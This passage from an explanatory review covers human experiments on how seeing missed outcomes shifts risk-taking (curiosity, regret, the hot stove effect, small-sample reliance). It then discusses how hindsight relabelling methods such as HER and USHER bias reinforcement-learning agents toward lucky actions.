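Experiments 5 and 6 replaced the sure option with a narrow coin flip between two similar payoffs, such as 30 or 34 points instead of a sure 32. People still took more risk with feedback, so the effect doesn't depend on one option being certain. The same shift appeared in Experiment 7, which tested 30 people in a Paris laboratory with higher stakes and added losses. The online results also held when the researchers put back nearly all of the participants they had excluded for careless or incomplete responses.

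Feedback made people gamble more whether or not the gamble was the better choice. In Experiment 1, it raised the odds of choosing the better option by 67% when the gamble was better and halved them when the sure amount was better. These two effects cancelled out. Across the experiments with partial feedback, the share of choices with the higher expected value did not change, and with complete feedback it fell by about 2 percentage points. The near-perfect balance is partly due to the design, in which the gamble was better in exactly half the problems. The same increase in gambling would do harm where most gambles are bad, and would help people who turn down too many good ones.

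Nasioulas and colleagues take the lack of improvement as evidence that feedback does not work by teaching people about the options. This evidence is weak by itself, because ten results of a one-in-ten gamble are too few to show whether the gamble is worth slightly more or slightly less than a sure amount. Even a perfect learner would have gained almost nothing from them.

### A change before the first outcome

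The timing of the effect is more persuasive evidence that expectations matter. Experiment 1 did not announce the feedback, and people gambled about equally often on the first choice of a block with or without it. The rates diverged sharply at the second choice. This could be rapid learning from one result, but participants had also just discovered whether the block came with feedback. Experiment 2 announced the feedback before each block, and people gambled more with feedback from the first choice, before they had seen any result for that problem.

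Complete feedback gave the same contrast between Experiments 3 and 4. In Experiment 6, however, participants knew about the feedback in advance but showed no clear shift on the first choice. Pooling all four experiments that announced the feedback still gives a clear first-choice effect, but pooling the two that didn't announce it gives none.

The jump at the second choice in the experiments without announcements also looks like a reaction to discovering that there was feedback. It was about the same size whether people had first chosen the gamble or the sure amount, and whether they had seen a zero or a gain. People had seen outcomes in earlier blocks, but any general lesson from those should also have carried over to blocks without feedback.

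This limits the analogy with AI training, which changes a model only after something has scored its output. A closer parallel would be a model that takes more risk because its instructions mention that someone will compare the results afterwards.

### Curiosity about the gamble

The two kinds of feedback have similar overall effects, but they differ once the gambles are sorted by their chance of winning. The regression coefficients that Nasioulas and colleagues report convert to these odds ratios:

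| Feedback | Experiment | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Partial | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Partial | 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Complete | 3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Complete | 4 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Complete | 6 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

With partial feedback, people gambled more whatever the chance of winning, and the pooled experiments show no reliable trend in the size of this effect as that chance rises. With complete feedback, the effect was almost absent when the chance of winning was low and grew as it rose.

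Nasioulas and colleagues explain the partial-feedback results by curiosity. People already know the sure amount, but they can find out what the gamble would pay only by choosing it. Curiosity explains why the shift appears on the first choice, since people can be curious before they have seen any results. It also explains why the shift persists when the gamble has only a 10% chance of winning.

Regret would have the opposite effect here. People who take the sure amount don't see the gamble's result, so partial feedback should make someone who wants to avoid regret more cautious, as it did in the 1996 experiments when people always saw the safer gamble's result. The two results are compatible, because the 1996 experiments mainly compared two arrangements of feedback, while the 2026 comparison was between feedback and none. But if both motives affected choices in 2026, curiosity must have had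 the stronger effect.

Curiosity does not fully explain the results either. A 50% chance is the most uncertain of the three, whether measured by information or by the spread of the payoffs, so seeing its result should be the most satisfying. But the odds ratios for partial feedback do not consistently peak at 50%. People may simply like to see something happen, however predictable it was, or the announcement may make gambling more exciting. The experiments recorded people's choices but not their reasons, so we cannot tell these motives apart.

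### A regret premium that counts wins

Curiosity cannot explain the results for complete feedback in the same way, because people see both outcomes whichever option they choose. Nasioulas and colleagues instead propose that anticipated regret adds a "regret premium" to the option that gives the better outcome most of the time. For example, someone who takes a sure amount over a gamble that wins nine times in ten will usually see that they could have had more.

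This premium is a result of win-counting, since it depends on how often an option wins. Classical regret theory derives risk attitudes from amplified regret instead, and the two rules predict opposite effects for these gambles. In the examples below, the gamble pays 60 points or nothing, and the sure amount equals the gamble's expected value. The last column gives the range of odds ratios from the three experiments with complete feedback.

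| Chance of 60 | Sure amount | Win-counting score | Amplified-regret score | Observed odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | −0.8 | +259.2 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| 50% | 30 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 to 2.3 |
| 90% | 54 | +0.8 | −259.2 | 1.9 to 2.6 |

If regret is amplified, complete feedback should make people more willing to take the long shot and less willing to take the near-certain gamble. The observed effect is in the opposite direction. Win-counting predicts the right direction but the wrong level, because it implies less gambling at 10% and no change at 50%.

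Nasioulas and colleagues recognise the problem at 10% and suggest also scaling the premium by the payoff of the option that wins more often, divided by the range of payoffs in the problem. One way to write this is to multiply each option's chance of coming out ahead by its payoff divided by that range. For the 90% gamble, this gives 0.9 × 60/60 = 0.9, against 0.1 × 54/60 = 0.09 for the sure amount, a net premium of 0.81. The same calculation gives 0.25 at 50% and 0.01 at 10%, which matches the pattern well.

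But the researchers added this adjustment after seeing the results, and it needs a test on new gambles. It is also odd for a theory of regret, because the premium favors avoiding frequent regret even when the rarer regret is nine times as large. The 90% gamble has the highest ratio, although winning it yields only 6 points more than the sure 54 and losing it means missing out on 54. Zeelenberg and colleagues' review instead multiplies the intensity of each possible regret by its probability. When both outcomes are shown, that rule would leave a ranking by expected value unchanged.

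Repetition may partly explain why frequency matters so much. Participants knew they would face each problem ten times in a row, whereas classical regret theory usually concerns a single choice. Someone who kept taking the sure 54 could expect to see the gamble beat it about nine times. An experiment that offered each gamble only once could test this explanation.

The choices also don't prove that regret was the cause. People often give high stated probabilities too little weight and low ones too much. If expecting to see both outcomes made them weigh the odds more accurately, a 90% gamble would become more appealing and a 10% gamble less. If people also gambled more in general when results were shown, the same rising pattern could appear without any regret. Measurements taken while people decide could help identify the cause. Bault, Wydoodt and Coricelli (2016) used eye-tracking to study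 regret in risky choices and reported results consistent with regret having an adaptive function.

### Older data and the BEAST model

The same pattern appears in data that Erev and colleagues published in 2017. Their 446 participants made five choices on each problem without feedback and then twenty with complete feedback. Nasioulas and colleagues reanalysed the 31 of the 150 problems that resembled their own. Gambling rose from 38% to 42% of choices, while participants still chose the option with the higher expected value about two-thirds of the time.

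The effect again grew with the chance of winning. This time feedback reduced gambling when the chance was 25% or less, with an odds ratio of about 0.74, as plain win-counting predicts. But the choices with feedback always came last, so practice or boredom may have contributed. The reanalysis also left out gambles with probabilities of 1% or 99%, so neither dataset shows how feedback affects choices like C and D, where one outcome is very rare.

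Erev and colleagues' data led to BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), an influential model of human choice that won a competition to predict people's decisions. BEAST scores each option by adding its expected value to an average of simulated outcomes. It draws these outcomes in four ways, three of which are biased. The unbiased method draws from the stated odds when there is no feedback and from the outcomes seen so far when there is. This method tends to favour whichever option gives the better result most often, and the model uses it more as feedback accumulates.

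Nasioulas and colleagues fitted BEAST to each participant in Experiments 1 to 6 and simulated the choices it predicted. The model reproduced the overall rise in gambling and, very accurately, how the effect grows with the chance of winning under complete feedback. But it wrongly predicted no shift on the first choice, even after an announcement, because it has no experience to use at that point. It also predicted the same growth under partial feedback, where the effect in people was flat, and wrongly predicted that people would be more likely to repeat a gamble after winning.

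People did the reverse, with odds of repeating a gamble after a win 0.38 times those after a loss. This tendency to stop after winning was strongest for 10% gambles and absent for 90% gambles. It also appeared in the data used to develop BEAST, with an odds ratio of 0.49. Nasioulas and colleagues attribute it to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a win makes another win less likely even when the two are independent.

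Some of these failures look easier to fix than others. A version of BEAST could start relying on its unbiased draws as soon as someone announces complete feedback, and a separate term for curiosity could handle partial feedback. The reaction to wins is harder to fix because learning from past outcomes is central to how the model treats feedback. But this reaction does not rule out learning altogether, as Nasioulas and colleagues suggest. People may have had some tendency to repeat a choice that had just paid off, outweighed by a stronger belief that their luck was about to run out.

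## How does seeing missed outcomes change what people learn from experience?

When people have to learn the odds from results, seeing what they missed can correct excessive caution, but it can also lead them to neglect rare disasters. In the experiments described so far, participants could usually read the odds on the screen. In most of those below, they choose repeatedly between two or three unlabelled buttons and can learn the odds only from the results. This is closer to training, since an AI agent also starts without a list of payoffs and probabilities.

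### How early bad luck becomes lasting caution

Suppose a learner chooses repeatedly between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The gamble pays 12 on average, but the learner doesn't know that. It tries the gamble first and keeps a running average of what the gamble has paid. It gambles again as long as that average is at least 10, and otherwise takes the sure 10.

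1. On the first try, the gamble pays nothing 40% of the time. The average is then 0, so the learner switches to the sure 10.
2. The sure 10 gives no news about the gamble. The average stays at 0, and the learner never goes back.
3. A learner that wins first has an average of 20. One loss brings the average down to 10, and a second brings it to 6.7, so this learner also leaves for good.

Such learners abandon the better option once their losses outnumber their wins. About half have done so by the third try. The chance of it happening at some point is 0.4 / 0.6, so two-thirds of them end up avoiding the better option forever.

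The opposite mistake, overvaluing the gamble, corrects itself. If the gamble wins only 40% of the time, it is worth 8. A learner that wins early will overestimate it, but will keep gambling until the new results lower its average enough that it switches to the sure 10. Even when the gamble wins half the time and is worth exactly 10, every learner eventually settles on the sure 10. Their choices therefore look risk-averse even though they have no dislike of risk.

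Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect. They offered it as an alternative to explaining caution by the character of people or organisations. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on a stove, hot or cold.

Of the four gambles in the running example, this learner ends up correctly rejecting A and C. All its lasting mistakes are overly cautious. It rejects B 90% of the time after a single try, because B usually pays 8. It also leaves D if the loss of 100 comes within the first 55 tries, which has a 42% chance.

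This can happen even if the learner doesn't avoid the gamble completely. In an example from Denrell (2024), *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, the learner just tries an option less often after a bad start. The option's payoffs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, the ten extra draws pull the expected final average down to 1/6, but if they average −1, the one extra draw only raises it to −2/3.

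Across all learners, the final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. With k first draws, h further draws after a good start and l after a bad one, the average error is

−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))

where σ is the standard deviation. The error grows in proportion to σ, so riskier options suffer more. Denrell proves that the average is too low for any distribution of payoffs if the learner always takes more samples after a better start. If it takes more after a worse start, the average is too high.

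Better statistics do not fully solve the problem. A Bayesian learner starts with correct beliefs about how good options tend to be and allows for the size of its sample. The final belief is unbiased when averaged over all such learners, because a rational learner cannot expect new evidence to move its belief in a known direction. But Denrell shows that when payoffs and prior beliefs both follow bell curves, most of these learners end up with beliefs below the average, while a minority end up far enough above it to compensate. The learner may also have good reason to stop testing early, since trying an option that looks bad loses points.

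### How missed outcomes can repair the error

Under complete feedback, the learner in the example sees what the gamble would have paid even when it takes the sure 10. It gets the same evidence whatever it chooses, so its average is no longer biased. After 100 rounds, fewer than 2% of such learners rate the gamble below 10, and further rounds can still correct their estimates. In this case, hindsight comparison makes the learner's attitude to risk more accurate.

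The repair works only if the learner uses the missed payoffs. Yechiam and Rakow (2016), in *The effect of foregone payoffs on choices from experience*, write this as a learning rule for the option that was not chosen:

new estimate = old estimate + γφ (missed payoff − old estimate)

Here φ is the learning rate, and γ is the weight of a missed payoff relative to an obtained one. A learner with γ = 0 ignores missed payoffs, and the hot stove effect returns, while a learner with γ = 1 learns as much from missed payoffs as from obtained ones.

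Yechiam and Rakow estimated γ, the weight people give to missed payoffs, by reanalysing the choices of 40 volunteers in four tasks of 100 rounds each. Participants saw both outcomes in every round, while the odds of one option slowly changed. A model that gave missed payoffs less weight than received ones fitted the choices within each task better. But a model that weighted them equally best predicted how the same person would choose in a different task, which suggests that the first model fitted better because it matched peculiarities of each task.

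Feedback can improve people's choices even when they know the odds. In *Effects of learning and feedback on risk preferences*, two groups learned the results of several different gambles they had already faced, one as single outcomes and the other as averages. Both then chose the option with the higher expected value more often than a group without feedback. Nasioulas and colleagues found no such improvement, possibly because their participants saw results from one gamble at a time and the two options were nearly equal in value.

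### Why people neglect rare events they have seen

Complete feedback supplies the evidence, but people don't seem to use all of it. A leading explanation is that they rely on small samples, basing each choice on a few past results even when they have seen many. Suppose a learner with a long, complete record recalls a few past rounds at random and picks the option that did better on average in those rounds. This is how often it would take each of the four gambles over a sure 10:

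| Gamble | Correct choice | Recalls 1 round | Recalls 5 rounds | Recalls 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12 (90%) or −40 (10%) | Sure 10 | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| B: 150 (10%) or 8 (90%) | B | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| C: 150 (1%) or 8 (99%) | Sure 10 | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| D: 12 (99%) or −100 (1%) | D | 99% | 95% | 82% |

With one round, the learner takes each gamble exactly as often as the gamble wins. With five, it still usually takes A and refuses B, as a win-counting agent would, even though it always compares average payoffs. It goes wrong because, more than half the time, the five rounds don't include A's loss.

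When it recalls twenty rounds, it usually gets A and B right but makes more mistakes on C and D. A 1% event that appears once in those twenty rounds looks like a 5% event, which is enough to make C look good or D look bad. Very rare events can therefore be overweighted as well as neglected, though neglect is still more common.

Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, reanalyse an experiment that shows how costly this neglect can be. In it, 246 online workers chose among three keys 100 times in each task, and saw the missed payoffs as well as their own. Two of the keys carried a small risk of losing 20 points. The researchers made the less dangerous of these keys less attractive by taking a "tax" off its usual payoff, as a government might do to discourage reckless behaviour. One group faced these options:

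| Option | Usual payoff | Chance of losing 20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.6 | None | 0.6 |
| Medium risk, low tax | 1.6 | 3% | 0.95 |
| Medium risk, high tax | 1.2 | 3% | 0.56 |
| High risk | 1.5 | 6% | 0.21 |

Under the high tax, the safe key was the best choice, but many people moved to the high-risk key, which now had the best usual payoff and the worst average. As a result, accidents (losses of 20 points) rose from about 2.6 to 3.8 per 100 choices. The high-risk key would have lost 20 points about six times in 100 rounds, and participants could see those losses whether or not they had chosen it. Too few observations therefore cannot explain their mistake, although they could explain the mistake in the earlier example, where an agent never sees its one-in-a-hundred loss.

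Other researchers had explained the same data by suggesting that about a third of participants react almost entirely to the latest result. Erev and colleagues tested this by fitting models to each person's choices under one tax and predicting that person's choices under another. The small-sample model predicted better for 64% of participants. The recency model also predicted reactions to the latest result more than twice as strong as those observed. Relying on small samples and reacting to the latest result would both lead people to neglect rare losses, so the dispute matters mainly for explaining why they do.

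*Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* suggests that people may draw on only a few past experiences because they are looking for regularities in their environment, rather than simply because their memory fails. If the odds keep changing, a few similar past cases could be a better guide than the average of all of them.

### Caution and neglect can pull in opposite directions

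The hot stove effect makes people avoid gambles with bad outcomes, while small samples make them overlook rare bad outcomes. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect and the tendency*, compared the two by repeating an experiment by Barron and Erev. Participants pressed one of two unmarked buttons 400 times and saw only the payoff of the button they chose. In both problems below, one button was a gamble that averaged 3.2 points and the other always paid 3.

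| Gamble | Hot stove effect predicts | Small samples predict | Gambled, Barron and Erev (48 people) | Gambled, Fujikawa (42 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (80%) or 0 (20%) | Less gambling | More gambling | 63% | 48% |
| 32 (10%) or 0 (90%) | Less gambling | Less gambling | 28% | 22% |

Participants in both experiments strongly avoided the long shot, where the two explanations make the same prediction. The predictions differ for the gamble that usually wins. Fujikawa interprets the 48% as a sign that the two tendencies roughly cancelled out, but individual participants varied widely. Three of Fujikawa's 42 participants pressed the 80% button only once in 400 rounds, and two never pressed it. The three may have stopped because they got a zero, but that cannot explain why the other two never tried it.

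Neither experiment had a complete-feedback version, and Fujikawa doesn't explain why the two groups differed so much. But if caution and neglect offset each other under partial feedback, revealing missed payoffs should remove the caution and leave the neglect. People should then take more risks, especially with gambles that usually win.

Yechiam and Rakow summarise several studies in which showing people foregone payoffs (what a rejected option would have paid) made them less risk-averse in repeated choices. These studies include *The effect of foregone payoffs on underweighting small probability events* (Yechiam and Busemeyer, 2006) and *Foregone with the Wind* (Grosskopf, Erev and Yechiam, 2006). The effect was greatest for risky options whose most common outcomes were good, and it also appeared when people chose among many options. It improves decisions about a gamble like D, which people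 should take, but worsens decisions about a gamble like A, where a rare loss is large enough to make the gamble a bad choice.

People may also be drawn to large payoffs that they missed. *Learning and the Economics of Small Decisions* (Erev and Haruvy, 2008) lists overreaction to attractive foregone payoffs as one of four robust ways learners fail to maximise their earnings. *You don't want to know what you're missing* (Otto and Love, 2010) reports that information about missed rewards made people much worse at choosing for the long term, because it drew attention to options that gave larger immediate rewards but less over time. That mistake concerns patience more than risk, but it also comes from adding accurate information.

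### When the usual winner is the worse choice

If people only counted wins, they would keep choosing a risky option that usually came out ahead, however much they lost by it. *Regret in Experience-Based Decisions* (Hayes and Wedell, 2021) tested this with 52 online participants, who chose repeatedly between a safer and a riskier option and saw both outcomes each time. The riskier option did better on 80% of draws, so choosing it minimized how often they would feel regret.

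Participants strongly preferred the riskier option when the two had the same expected value and every outcome was a gain. A risk-neutral learner who knew the exact averages would have been indifferent. The preference weakened when the safer option had the higher expected value or when both options sometimes produced losses. A learner who only counted wins would not have changed preference in either case, as long as the riskier option still won 80% of the time.

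Hayes and Wedell could account for the results with a learning model that combines how much an option paid with how it compared with the alternative, and that weights gains and losses unequally. People therefore seem to learn partly by counting wins. An agent trained on a mixture of absolute scores and comparisons might behave similarly, and frequent wins would then sway it unless the stakes were large enough to outweigh them.

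Participants also rated their outcomes on half of the trials, and the ratings showed large effects of regret and rejoicing. This confirms that they noticed the comparison and cared about it, but these feelings may not have caused their choices. The comparison could have affected the feelings and the choices separately.

### What people do after feeling regret

Brain damage provides more direct evidence on whether emotion matters. Bault and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Camille and colleagues in which people chose between two lotteries and rated how they felt about the results. Missing a better outcome from the other lottery affected healthy participants' feelings more than missing one from their own, and it produced a stronger skin response, a sign of emotional arousal. According to a thesis by Workie, the patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead,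 showed no regret and did not use what they had missed when making decisions.

Such patients also do worse than healthy people in repeated gambling tasks. Marcatto, Cosulich and Ferrante (2015), in *Once bitten, twice shy*, take this to mean that the patients cannot learn from earlier emotional experiences. Regret would then be useful because it makes people take missed outcomes into account. But damage to the region may also impair other parts of learning, so poor results alone cannot show that a lack of regret was the cause.

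In a 2005 brain-imaging study of healthy people, Coricelli and colleagues found that the same circuitry is involved in feeling and anticipating regret. This suggests that a recent regret could make people try harder to avoid the next one. Bault and colleagues' eye-tracking study of 20 adults fits this idea. Participants who looked back and forth more between their own result and the one they had missed also made choices that reflected more anticipated regret.

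Marcatto and colleagues tested how regret affects people's willingness to repeat a good decision. Students played a rigged game of blackjack in which they reached 18, and most sensibly stopped. The dealer then won with 19. Half of those who had stopped learned that another card would have given them 20 and a win, and the other half learned that it would have made them lose anyway. When they reached 18 again in a second round, 44% of those who had missed a win took another card, compared with 24% of the others.

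The two groups differed in what they had learned as well as in how they felt. An emotionless learner that trusted single results too much would also conclude from a missed win that drawing at 18 is a good idea. Participants' regret ratings predicted switching better than the type of feedback did, but the ratings may also reflect how seriously each person took the missed card.

In a second experiment, participants played a different game after the blackjack. They could turn over up to ten cards, earning €0.50 for each of nine red queens but losing everything if they found the single black one. Stopping after five cards gives the highest expected winnings. Participants who had regretted stopping at 18 in blackjack turned over more cards than the other groups, and 56% of them continued until they hit the black queen, which the researchers had placed eighth. Regret about stopping in blackjack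 seems to have made them avoid stopping in the card game too.

Imaging studies by Büchel, Brassen and colleagues found a similar reaction. Participants who learned they could have won more by continuing took more risk in the next round, although they knew the rounds were independent. When they took more risk, activity changed in the ventral striatum, a region involved in processing regret.

Comparison can also make people more cautious, even without regret. In *How comparing decision outcomes affects subsequent decisions*, Raeva, van Dijk and Zeelenberg (2011) had students open one of two doors that could hide €1 or €10. Everyone found €1. The 164 students in the analysis, including some who had no choice of doors, then named the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of a hypothetical gamble with equal chances of paying €100 or €1,000.

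| What they had seen | Average sure payment |
|---|---|
| €10 behind the other door | €423 |
| €1 behind the other door | €455 |
| Other door stayed closed | €577 |
| Only one door | €550 |
| No doors, just €1 | €544 |

The gamble's expected value was €550. Students who had seen behind both doors valued it at about €100 less than the others did, even if they had nothing to regret. The difference between the first two rows was too small to be reliable. Raeva and colleagues suggest that comparing outcomes once puts people in a frame of mind to keep comparing. No real money was at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real gambles.

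### Which effects need emotion?

A learner that only averages its results will show the hot stove effect, even without emotion. An RL agent that has almost stopped choosing a good gamble is in much the same position, because it gets few new results that could change its policy. A learner can also neglect rare events without emotion, and can end up favoring the option that wins most often just by consulting too few results.

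Learning from missed outcomes can work without feelings. Marcatto and colleagues point to regret matching, an algorithm from game theory in which a player becomes more likely to choose actions that would have paid more in the past. The algorithm adds up the size of every gain and shortfall, so with a long enough record it would choose correctly on all four gambles. A version that counted only how often the other option did better would make the win-counting mistakes on A and B.

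Some human reactions take more than counting which option won. People who gamble more as soon as an experimenter announces feedback, for instance, must be anticipating it. People also carry regret from blackjack into a different card game, although the experiment with the doors suggests that a habit of comparing might be enough to explain this. The lesion studies are the best evidence that people need emotion to make use of what they missed. An AI agent doesn't need emotion for this, because its training algorithm applies the comparison directly.

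## Does relabelling failures as successes teach an agent to rely on chance?

Relabelling failures as successes can teach an agent to rely on chance, but only when the results of its actions are partly random. If the same action always has the same result, the new label is accurate and useful. But when the agent reached a result by luck, the label makes its action look like a dependable way to get that result.

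### How Hindsight Experience Replay works

Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the technique in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), and researchers usually call it HER. It suits agents that must reach many different goals and get a reward only when they succeed. The agent receives the goal as part of its input, so one neural network can learn to pursue all of them. Training repeats five steps:

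1. The program gives the agent a goal, such as pushing an object to a certain spot.
2. The agent acts. The program saves every step of the run in a replay buffer, noting the state (the agent's situation), the goal, the action, the next state and the reward.
3. After the run, the program picks a state that the agent actually reached and treats it as the goal.
4. It saves the steps again with this new goal and recalculates the rewards, so a run that earned nothing now includes a success.
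5. The learning algorithm draws random steps from the buffer and uses them to update the agent's Q-values. A Q-value estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given state while pursuing a given goal.

As Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) explain in *USHER*, programs usually draw four or eight relabelled goals for every original one.

Relabelling helps most when success is rare. In one standard test, the agent starts with a row of bits, all set to 0, and must match a random pattern by flipping one bit at a time. A row of 16 bits has 65,536 possible patterns, and a run passes through fewer than 20 of them. An agent that flips bits at random will almost never earn a reward, so ordinary RL has almost nothing to learn from. But every run ends at some pattern, and relabelling that pattern as the goal makes the run a correct example of how to reach it. *Hindsight policy gradients*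 (2017), which applies the idea to a different family of RL algorithms, reports stable and efficient learning on the 16-bit version.

Andrychowicz and colleagues used HER to train a simulated robot arm to push objects, slide them, and pick them up and place them. The same algorithms failed to learn these tasks without relabelling. The pick-and-place policy worked well on a physical robot without further training.

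### Two theorems about bias

The lesson is correct because flipping a bit always has the same effect. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) proved that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other and sometimes tries every action. On average, its updates point in the same direction as those of ordinary Q-learning. If the number of states is finite, learning can settle only at the true Q-values.

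Relabelling changes how often each combination of state, action and goal appears in the buffer, but it can't change what the action does. The algorithm therefore trains more on some combinations than others, and everything it learns about each one is true.

Their other theorem concerns an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there for the rest of the run. If this action is added to any environment with a finite number of states, then wherever HER's estimates settle, they are too high for the action, for every goal and from every state in which the agent can still move.

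Each time the agent jumps, relabelling treats the state where it landed as the goal, so jumping never fails in the relabelled runs. Each label is accurate for its own run, but it leaves out the other places where a jump with that goal would probably have ended.

The theorem proves that HER overvalues the jump, but not that the agent will choose it over a better action. Blier and Ollivier tested this in a space whose edges wrap around, where the agent moves along one axis at a time and a little random noise shifts each move. When they added the jump to a four-dimensional version, HER failed to learn, while ordinary Q-learning and a method of their own succeeded. Without the jump, HER learned fastest, even though every move was still noisy. This is probably because the noise was the same whichever move the agent chose, so it didn't bias HER towards any particular action.

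### Ten goals and a random jump

A one-step example shows how relabelling can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose there are ten goals, and a random jump lands on each 10% of the time. The agent also has an aimed action for each goal, which reaches that goal 30% of the time and otherwise lands on no goal. Aiming is therefore three times as likely as jumping to reach a given goal.

The program stores each run once with its original goal and once with the goal it reached, if it reached one. Assume that the agent tries the jump equally often for all ten goals but tries each aimed action only for its own goal. After 100 jumps for each goal and 100 aimed attempts at goal 7, the buffer holds these records for goal 7:

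| Records for goal 7 | Random jump | Aimed action |
|---|---|---|
| Original copies | 100, with 10 successes | 100, with 30 successes |
| Relabelled copies | 100, all successes | 30, all successes |
| Success rate in the buffer | 110 / 200 = 55% | 60 / 130 = 46% |
| True success rate | 10% | 30% |

An agent that chooses by these averages will jump. Relabelling raises the jump's estimate more because jumps meant for the other nine goals count as successes for goal 7 when they land there, while their failures count only against the goals they missed. For the aimed action, relabelling only duplicates its own successes. If the program relabelled only the runs that missed, the estimates would be 53% for the jump and 30% for the aimed action. With four relabelled copies per run, they would be 82% and 68%, and with eight, 90% and 79%.

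The reversal depends on which goals the agent tries each action for. If it tried the goal-7 action equally often for all ten goals, relabelling would also credit that action with successes from runs meant for other goals, and its estimate would rise to 83%. Both estimates would then be too high, but the agent would rank the actions correctly. The ranking would also be correct if the agent tried the action for each of the other goals only about a tenth as often as for goal 7. So the danger is greatest for an agent that has already learned where its aimed actions go, because it has little reason to use them for other goals.

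### Attempts to correct the bias

In *ARCHER*, Lanka and Wu (2018) traced the bias to the agent's behaviour, because an agent heading for one goal takes actions it probably would not have taken when heading for another. Relabelling does not account for this, so it overstates how likely the policy is to behave that way when it pursues the new goal. Lanka and Wu corrected for this by giving relabelled steps higher rewards than real ones, which pushes the policy towards the actions in the relabelled runs. This sped up learning in two simulated tasks, in which a robot arm had to touch a target or flick a spinner to a chosen angle.

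Those tasks had random starting positions and targets but no random events during a run. Where the outcomes of actions depend on luck, the same remedy would make the problem worse. If relabelled successes counted double in the ten-goal example, the estimated value of the jump would rise from 0.55 to 1.05, while the estimated value of aiming would rise only from 0.46 to 0.69.

In each update, Blier and Ollivier's method raises the estimate for the goal the agent reached and adjusts the estimate for another goal, chosen independently of what happened. Misses therefore count as often as they should. The method is unbiased even when outcomes are random, but its estimates are noisier. It could not learn to push a block with a simulated robot arm, a task HER learns easily.

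USHER keeps the relabelled data and corrects it with weights. Schramm and colleagues describe HER's problem as "survivorship bias". If a random event stops a robot from reaching a goal, that run will never carry the goal as its hindsight label, so the label appears only on runs in which the event didn't happen. In their words, HER tends to want to "run red lights". They worked out the size of the error. Leaving out some of their notation, the chance of seeing next state s′ among the records relabelled with goal g is

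P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and P(g | …) is the chance that relabelling will pick g. The fraction at the end is the error. When a jump lands on goal 7, the fraction is 1 / 0.1, so that landing appears ten times too often in the relabelled records. For the aimed action, the fraction is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. In a deterministic environment, the state and action determine the next state, so the fraction is always 1, which is consistent with Blier and Ollivier's theorem.

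Dividing by this fraction isn't enough, because the relabelled records contain no misses to weight. USHER therefore also draws some goals at random, which adds misses to the data. If half the records for each goal came from random draws, USHER's formula would give each jump that hit its goal a weight of 0.18 and each miss a weight of 2. The weighted success rate would be exactly 10%. The same calculation gives 30% for the aimed action.

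In practice, a neural network has to estimate these probabilities. Schramm and colleagues got the best performance by limiting the weights to between about 0.77 and 1.3, which leaves some bias in exchange for steadier learning. They compared the two methods on several tasks that involve luck:

| Task | Source of luck | HER | USHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a shortcut | Shortcut stops the robot 75% of the time | Takes the shortcut | Takes the long, safe path |
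| Wrap-around space | Random jump, then frozen | Always jumps | Learns to reach its goals |
| Traffic light | Random starting colour | Runs the red light | Waits |
| Ball-throwing robot | 50% chance of wind | 55% success | 75% success |
| Wheeled robot, simulated | Fast route sometimes blocked | About 50% success | Nearly 100% success |
| Wheeled robot, physical | Fast route sometimes blocked | 4 of 10 goals | 6 of 10 goals |

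Ten trials are too few to tell the physical results apart, but the simulated results are clear. When the fast route was blocked, the robot trained with HER kept driving into the obstacle, while the one trained with USHER hit it once and then went round. On robot-arm tasks without randomness, the two methods did equally well. USHER's main drawback is that it needs about 2.5 times as many neural-network evaluations for each update. Its guarantee also assumes that the agent can see everything that affects what happens next. This was not quite true of the throwing robot, because the wind stayed the same throughout each run.

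### Relabelling for language and robot agents

Developers of language agents have the same reason to want relabelling, since agents often fail and each attempt costs money. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies it to agents that browse websites and call online tools. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses hindsight to decide which actions in a run deserve credit.

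| System | What hindsight changes | Reported gain | Luck in the tasks | Risk-taking measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHER (March 2026) | The goal of a failed run | 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successes only | Unreliable online tools | No |
| Learning from Hindsight (July 2026) | The instruction for a failed run, and the scores of its whole group | Matches GRPO with about a fifth of the runs; 56% success against 22% on a physical robot | None built into the simulation; some on the physical robot | No |
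| RELACE (October 2026) | The credit for each action | 5.5 points on household tasks and 5.6 on shopping tasks over GiGPO, a similar method without hindsight | Hidden information, so a guess can be lucky | No |

AgentHER rewrites the goal and leaves the run unchanged. In one of Ding's examples, an agent working on a software project had to list which of its open issues had not been updated for 30 days, and found none. The new goal is to list all its open issues with their labels and dates, which the agent had collected. The agent did not rely on luck, so the relabelled run is a sound lesson.

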